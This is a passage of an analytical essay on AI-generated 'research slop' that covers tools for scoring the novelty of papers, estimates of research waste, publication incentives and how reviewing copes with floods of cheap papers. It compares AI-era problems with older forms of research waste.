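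### Attempts to score substance and novelty

None of the six measures tests whether a result is new or worth having, and a lack of novelty or value seems to have been the main problem with many of the AI papers in the benchmark. Tang and colleagues report that the volunteers who reviewed FARS papers gave them an average of 2.46 out of 4 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Contribution scores also correlated most strongly with overall ratings, at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation. Reviewers praised the soundness of the methods in 63.5 percent of reviews and novelty in 31.9 percent.

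Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, tries to score contribution directly. The tool mainly checks citations, but an experimental part has an LLM rate a paper's claims on five scales taken from the philosophy of science:

- the share of claims that are specific and that evidence could refute
- how many claims are new predictions and not adjustments made to fit the data
- whether the paper connects separate research communities
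- how many problems it claims to solve, weighed against the limitations it admits
- how severely it tests its claims, for example with ablations and strong baselines

The overall score multiplies contribution by measures of internal consistency and citation quality, so a paper with no contribution would rightly score zero even if its citations were perfect.

Samsonau tested the contribution part on 20 well-known papers by writing down 38 expectations about which should score higher, and the tool met 30 of them. Random scores would meet about half. But Samsonau chose the expectations and adjusted the tool while using these papers, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on others. In one mistake, the tool gave a paper from RECOVERY, a large trial of Covid-19 treatments, a score of 0.278, just below the 0.281 it gave a paper on LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor that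 other laboratories couldn't confirm. Samsonau acknowledges that the tool underrates clinical trials. The LLM also sometimes classes statements that are true by logic as claims that evidence could refute, so it may give credit for claims that rule nothing out.

Another approach is to ask reviewers whether a paper's main answer was predictable from the design of the study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models wrote 20 reviews of five papers by AI research agents. They gave the papers good marks for correctness and low ones for novelty and generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer "partly" predictable. This question addresses a paper's substance much more directly than a count of cross-references does. But "partly" could describe most experiments, and a rating that hardly varies can't distinguish an empty paper from a good one.

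Samsonau leaves out novelty on the grounds that people can judge it only in retrospect. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) similarly says that researchers have not agreed on what novelty means as a measurable property. People can often check right away whether somebody has already published a method, though they may be able to judge how important a new idea is only in retrospect.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assesses the novelty of conference submissions. The system collects the papers a submission cites, searches for others, and ranks them all by how close they are in meaning to the submission. It then compares the submission's claimed contributions with the 20 closest. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, its conclusions about novelty matched the human reviewers' 75.3 percent of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8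 percent of the time.

This doesn't mean the system judges novelty better than a person does. GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, combined the human reviewers' scattered comments into the reference assessments, and decided whether the two matched. Its decisions may well have been biased toward its own wording. When the system and the reviewers disagreed, the system usually judged the paper to be more novel than the reviewers did, as LLM judges tend to do.

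Citation counts wouldn't be a much better test of these tools, because promotional papers tend to get more citations. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) had LLMs write up the same research in different styles, so that they could measure the boldness of 8,485 ICLR submissions separately from their content. Submissions with more visionary framing tended to get more citations, even after controlling for reviewers' assessments. A tool that gave higher scores to grand language could therefore seem to predict which papers would matter.

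The tool by Afzal and colleagues has the best chance of catching the invented paper, because it is the only one of these tools that looks for earlier versions of the same idea. A search by meaning could find the original paper on cosine decay despite the new name. But the system compares only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper. If the invented paper's formula first appears in the method section, and the earlier parts mention only "harmonic rate modulation", the system might still miss the match.

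## Whether AI research slop differs in kind from earlier research waste

A person could have written the invented paper in 2016. Even before ChatGPT, the slop scores that Oh and colleagues designed for AI-written papers were higher for rejected conference papers. AI may therefore have added to an old problem without creating a new one. Medical researchers call much of the old problem *research waste*, meaning research that yields no usable knowledge because its question, design, publication or reporting was poor.

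### The 85 percent estimate

The best-known estimate of research waste comes from Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*. They divide medical research into four stages, and a study can become useless at any of them:

- *Question*: Patients and doctors may not need the answer. Only 9 percent of patients with osteoarthritis of the knee wanted more research on drugs, but over 80 percent of the trials in such patients tested drugs.
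- *Design*: The study may be open to bias or ignore earlier evidence. Of 24 authors whose trials had joined existing reviews of the evidence, only 11 had known of those reviews when they planned their trials.
- *Publication*: Researchers never publish more than half of studies in full.
- *Report*: The paper may leave out what others need, such as a usable description of the treatment.

Chalmers and Glasziou put the loss at roughly half in each of the last three stages and gave no figure for the first. If a study has to survive all three, the share lost is

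$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$$

which they reported as "greater than 85%". In a later post, Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, go through the same sum with 100 projects. Researchers publish 50 of them, 25 of those have usable reports, and 12 or 13 of those have no serious design flaw that the researchers could have avoided.

Multiplying the halves assumes that well-designed studies are no more likely than others to be published. If all 25 usable reports described well-designed studies, the loss would be 75 percent, and if none did, it would be 100 percent. Glasziou and Chalmers cite evidence that the link between design and publication is modest, so the assumption probably doesn't change the figure much.

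A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every study as either useful or worthless. A trial planned without a review of earlier evidence can still help patients, and a report that omits one outcome may contain three others. The evidence also came mainly from clinical trials. Chalmers and Glasziou thought it reasonable to assume that other research had the same problems, although they noted that over two thirds of British government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to basic science. The percentage of studies wasted can also differ from the percentage of money wasted, because large trials cost more than small ones. Bond University's *Waste in medical research* still gives the figure as over 85 percent and converts it to more than $100 billion a year.

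Glasziou and Chalmers also say that publishing lost studies and repairing bad reports might recover up to 75 percent of the waste, but by their own figures the maximum seems to be about 43 percent. Of every 100 projects, 50 have design flaws that nobody can repair afterwards, so the number of useful projects could rise from 12.5 to 50 at most. That would recover 37.5 of the 87.5 wasted projects.

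The estimate is good evidence that people wasted a great deal of research without LLMs, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. Much of this waste isn't slop. An excellent trial that nobody publishes is wasted even though it has substance. The invented paper is published and reproducible but lacks substance because it was badly designed, as its authors took no account of existing work on cosine decay. Research slop overlaps mostly with waste at the question and design stages, and Chalmers and Glasziou couldn't quantify the waste at the question stage.

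### Correct papers that nobody needed

Some of the older waste looks much more like slop. In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis wrote about the mass production of meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing studies. The first meta-analysis of a set of trials can be very useful, but doctors may learn nothing new from the tenth, even if every number in it is correct. This duplication is easy to document. Ioannidis described 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression that had appeared in about seven years. His rough personal guess was that only about 3 percent of all meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful.

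Researchers also learned to split one study into several papers. By 1981 the practice was familiar enough for *Science* to run an article about the "least publishable unit", the smallest piece of work a journal will accept. Each paper can be true and competently written, but readers would have been better off with one.

A simulation that Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath published in 2016 shows how such habits could spread without anyone intending it. (Their bad papers report false results, not empty ones.) Each simulated laboratory has a statistical power $W$, the chance that it detects an effect that is real, and puts an amount of effort $e$ between 1 and 100 into each study. Its chance of reporting an effect that isn't real is

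$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\,e}$$

More effort means fewer false results but also fewer studies. Occasionally an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies, with small random changes, the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot. Over many rounds, effort falls to almost nothing because careless laboratories publish more and are therefore copied more.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory with a power of 0.8 has a false positive rate of 0.05 at an effort of 75 and 0.67 at an effort of 1. If one hypothesis in ten is true, this drop in effort raises the share of reported effects that are false from 36 to 88 percent. When they also let laboratories repeat one another's studies and punished those whose results failed to replicate, effort declined more slowly but still declined.

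A simulation can show that these incentives are enough to produce bad methods, but not that they did. Still, the same selection should gradually eliminate any practice that takes time and earns no reward, such as checking whether a paper adds anything new.

### The case for continuity

The argument that AI research slop is just more of the same goes roughly like this:

1. Universities and funders still reward researchers for the number of papers they publish.
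2. Before LLMs, these rewards had already produced many papers of little value.
3. AI-written papers have the same defects as those earlier papers.
4. People made the same complaints when other technologies made publishing cheaper, and research survived.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about rewards. França and Monserrat expect LLMs to amplify academia's worst incentives, and even people who regard AI as a serious new threat also blame the rewards. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) mentions medical students who collect conference submissions and fellowships that depend on the length of a CV. Supporting the second premise requires evidence like the 185 meta-analyses.

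The third premise is plausible but less certain. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples show that people produce decorative mathematics and unexplained gains without AI. But these defects may be more or less common in AI-written papers, and similar defects in different proportions would still be a change of some sort.

Complaints about cheap publishing are old. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing multitude of books would return Europe to barbarism. It didn't, but scholars also invented ways to cope, including journals, indexes and eventually peer review. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that we can leave those arrangements unchanged.

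How well research has coped is also debatable. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the yearly number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. They rely on several rough measures of progress, such as scientists' ratings of Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, and admit that each has problems. For instance, one measure of how disruptive a paper is doesn't count AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein structures, as disruptive. Harder problems could also explain a slowdown, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they explain much of it because new fields keep opening up. They suspect that overproduction is partly to blame, because scientists can read only so many papers and, when there are too many, rely on the ones that are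 already famous.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the same incentive can have very different effects if responding to it becomes much easier.

### When a paper costs almost nothing to write

Suppose a published paper is worth $B$ to its author, writing and submitting it costs $C$, and the chance of acceptance is $p$. The author gains on average by submitting if

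$$pB > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B}$$

If acceptance is worth 100 units of effort and a paper takes 30, the paper is worth submitting when its chance of acceptance is above 30 percent. If the paper takes only 1 unit, a chance just above 1 percent is enough.

How much this matters depends on how many weak papers are waiting to be written. Imagine that the authors in some field could write 100 papers with a 50 percent chance of acceptance and 1,000 with a 5 percent chance, and that reviewers together spend 12 hours on each submission:

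| | Cost of 30 | Cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger papers submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Weaker papers submitted | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stronger papers accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Weaker papers accepted | 0 | 50 |
| Hours of reviewing | 1,200 | 13,200 |

Half of the accepted papers are now weak, although reviewers are as careful and authors as honest as before. If the reviewers don't have 13,200 hours, they will have to read faster. They may then accept more than 5 percent of the weak papers, which would make even more of them worth submitting.

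One objection is that AI saves more work in writing than in research. A team that needs telescope time or 500 patients still has to get them. But plenty of research needs only a computer and somebody else's data. Barnett and Spick report that they could produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes without a person choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. They describe papers made by applying one formula to many different combinations of variables from open health databases, and estimate that for some datasets these mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate research by ten to one. Their post doesn't explain how they got that ratio.

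Paper mills, businesses that manufacture papers and sell authorship of them, were using templates before LLMs. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) contrasts individual misdeeds in the past with today's "industrial pipeline", which makes the past sound less organised than it was. The difference now is that an ordinary researcher can cheaply do what used to require a mill.

Institutions can also raise the cost again. If a rejection costs the author $L$ in reputation, submitting pays only if

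$$p > \frac{C + L}{B + L}$$

With $C = 1$, $B = 100$ and $L = 20$, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 17.5 percent. A submission fee of 29 would restore the original 30 percent, but it would also keep out good researchers who can't pay. Barnett and Spick would rather lower the benefit, for example by having funders judge people on their five best papers. They are less hopeful about requiring authors to register a study before seeing the data, since a fraudster with an AI could register thousands of possible analyses.

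### Can checking become cheap too?

If AI made checking a paper as easy as writing one, the volume of papers would matter much less. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, doubts that this will happen. He titled his editorial of 16 July 2026 *AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive*.

Thorp had given his reasons for doubt earlier in the year, in *Hating and loving AI in 2026*. He recalls salespeople promising that CD-ROMs for chemistry classes, online courses and electronic health records would save labour. He found that he could do more with them but needed more money and staff. *Science* now uses software to look for altered images and missing data, and Thorp says that its papers are better for it. But the journal has to license the software, pay people to interpret its reports and deal with every problem that turns up.

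*批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* ("Ten angles for refuting the *Science* editor's recent views on AI", Huxiu, 2026) is Zhao Bin's reply to Thorp's editorial. Zhao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees that invented citations and heavier reviewing loads are real problems. But he argues that Thorp treats early problems as permanent, which he compares to judging the internet by its early spam. He also complains that the editorial gives no figures for rejections, false alarms or editors' time, and that it leaves out the labour AI saves elsewhere in science. He sees the pressure to publish as the underlying cause, and argues that a master's student who has to publish in the second year will use whatever tool makes that possible.

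Zhao is right to ask for figures, and the burden on an editor isn't the burden on science as a whole. But even if Thorp is protecting an expensive journal's position, as Zhao suggests, checking may still have become more work. Zhao offers few figures himself. He also more or less accepts Thorp's premise when he lists the people who lose from the present system, saying that AI has made producing junk papers a hundred times more efficient.

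So the two mostly disagree about how checking will develop. It will probably become easy to check for errors first, because software already finds those more easily than a lack of contribution. A larger share of the remaining bad papers would then be correct but contribute nothing.

### Shared models and similar papers

Human researchers follow fashions, but they have different teachers, libraries and interests. If thousands of them ask the same few models what to study, their papers may become more alike. Suppose ten laboratories each pick one of 100 equally good projects at random. On average, they will cover between nine and ten different projects. If they all choose from the same five that a model suggests, they will cover five at most, even if each paper looks good by itself.

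The largest study of whether AI narrows research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of which *Nature* accepted. It used a language model trained to recognise AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts, and found 310,957 among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

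Hao and colleagues measured breadth by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space in which papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI-assisted papers. Papers that cited the same earlier work were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues interpret this as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results. The availability of data seemed to be a much better explanation of where scientists used AI than a topic's popularity or funding.

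The contraction of 4.63 percent is small, and some of it may come from how the papers were compared. Papers that share any method tend to have similar abstracts, so a batch of papers that all use X-ray crystallography might also cover a narrower range than a mixed batch. The comparison may also partly explain the finding that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much more alike than the closest pairs that do. There were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so one would expect the closest of them to be more alike.

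Above all, the study's data mainly cover decades of older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, rather than AI that writes papers. Hao and colleagues call their results for the LLM era preliminary and say they can't fully establish cause. The study makes it plausible that a popular tool can draw scientists toward the same questions, but it provides little evidence on whether LLMs give them the same answers. Persuasion describes more direct evidence from about 2,000 college application essays, in which AI-written texts added fewer new ideas to the pool than human ones. Unlike researchers, however, college applicants aren't expected to contribute to knowledge.

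### Papers that nobody understands

Somebody usually understands the work behind ordinary research waste. For example, a researcher who writes a redundant meta-analysis can explain which trials it includes and why. If an AI research agent chooses the question, runs the analysis and writes the paper, there may be nobody who understands the work well enough to explain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this could do lasting harm, because solving problems is also how scientists come to understand a subject. They compare using AI to skip that work to taking a forklift to the gym. One of their examples is the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people left the field. His papers were hard to follow and had answered the most prominent questions, so newcomers had little to gain from entering it, though Thurston thought plenty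 of interesting problems remained.

Thurston's example shows that answers can arrive faster than understanding, but it also weakens the claim that this danger is new, since he fully understood his theorems and worked long before LLMs. People have also put their names on papers they didn't understand, sometimes by buying authorship from a paper mill. The blogger sphelps similarly argues that human authorship has always been a "leaky" sign of reliability.

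Readers of a single paper may not be much worse off if its author doesn't understand it, since the author's understanding doesn't change whether a proof is correct or a paper is empty. The loss comes later, when someone has a question, finds a gap or wants to know which failed approaches the paper left out. A current AI system might answer some of these questions, but only if the authors' own agents kept good records. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on what AI can do. A commenter on their essay objected that it describes the LLMs of mid-2025, while the company leaders it responds to are predicting much more capable systems.

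### Defects that are harder to see

Bad prose no longer helps editors much to spot weak papers. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs De Vaan, who led a study of LLM-assisted papers, calls this "a really important and challenging problem" for evaluators. But editors have lost signals before. When word processors and typesetting programs let anyone produce professional-looking pages, reviewers learned to ignore appearance.

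An argument that looks technically competent is harder to learn to ignore. *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who took a while to realise that a published paper with ideas contributed by an AI was nonsense. He expects more papers to get through review because their formalism is sophisticated. Zhao writes that three years ago anyone could spot an AI-written paper at a glance, and that now it takes a professional reviewer. He counts this as progress. The tools have improved, but this also means reviewers need longer to reject the bad papers.

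Oppenheim's example is a false paper, so it doesn't show that correct but empty papers are getting harder to recognise. The invented paper would be just as hard to detect if its authors had written every word themselves. As models improve, more of their papers will also contain real results and so won't be slop.

### What would settle the question

A difference in degree means more of the same waste, which existing remedies could handle if people applied enough of them. A difference in kind would require something the older waste lacked, such as a new defect, a new cause, or a point at which a remedy that used to work stops working. People sometimes say "kind" when they mean only that the increase is enormous, but an enormous difference in degree can be more urgent than a difference in kind.

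No defect found so far is unique to AI-written papers. Researchers could test this better by giving specialists human and AI papers on the same questions, including rejected human papers, without revealing who wrote them, and asking for each paper's main fault. To test the effect of shared models, they could give the same question to groups using one model, groups using several and groups using none, and count the distinct ideas each produces.

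An experiment could also separate the effect of incentives from that of the technology. A funder could randomly assign some applicants to submit only their five best papers and others to submit their full lists. If the first group wrote far fewer empty papers despite having the same access to AI, Zhao would have good evidence that the reward system is the main cause. If the difference were small, he would have to explain why people keep producing papers that no longer help them.

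AI research slop would most plausibly differ in kind from earlier waste if it caused reviewing to break down. The made-up example above shows how the flooding that Nishal and colleagues worry about might do this, if hurried reviewers accept more weak papers and so encourage more submissions of that kind. Organisers could test for this by adding papers known to be empty to light and heavy reviewing loads, with the reviewers' general consent. A steady rise in mistakes as loads increase would suggest a difference of degree, while a sudden jump would suggest that reviewing had stopped filtering out weak papers.

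NeurIPS review committees agreed with each other about as well in 2021 as in 2014, despite a large increase in submissions. But most of the extra papers came with extra authors, many of whom could also review, whereas an AI research agent can add a hundred submissions without adding anyone qualified to review them.
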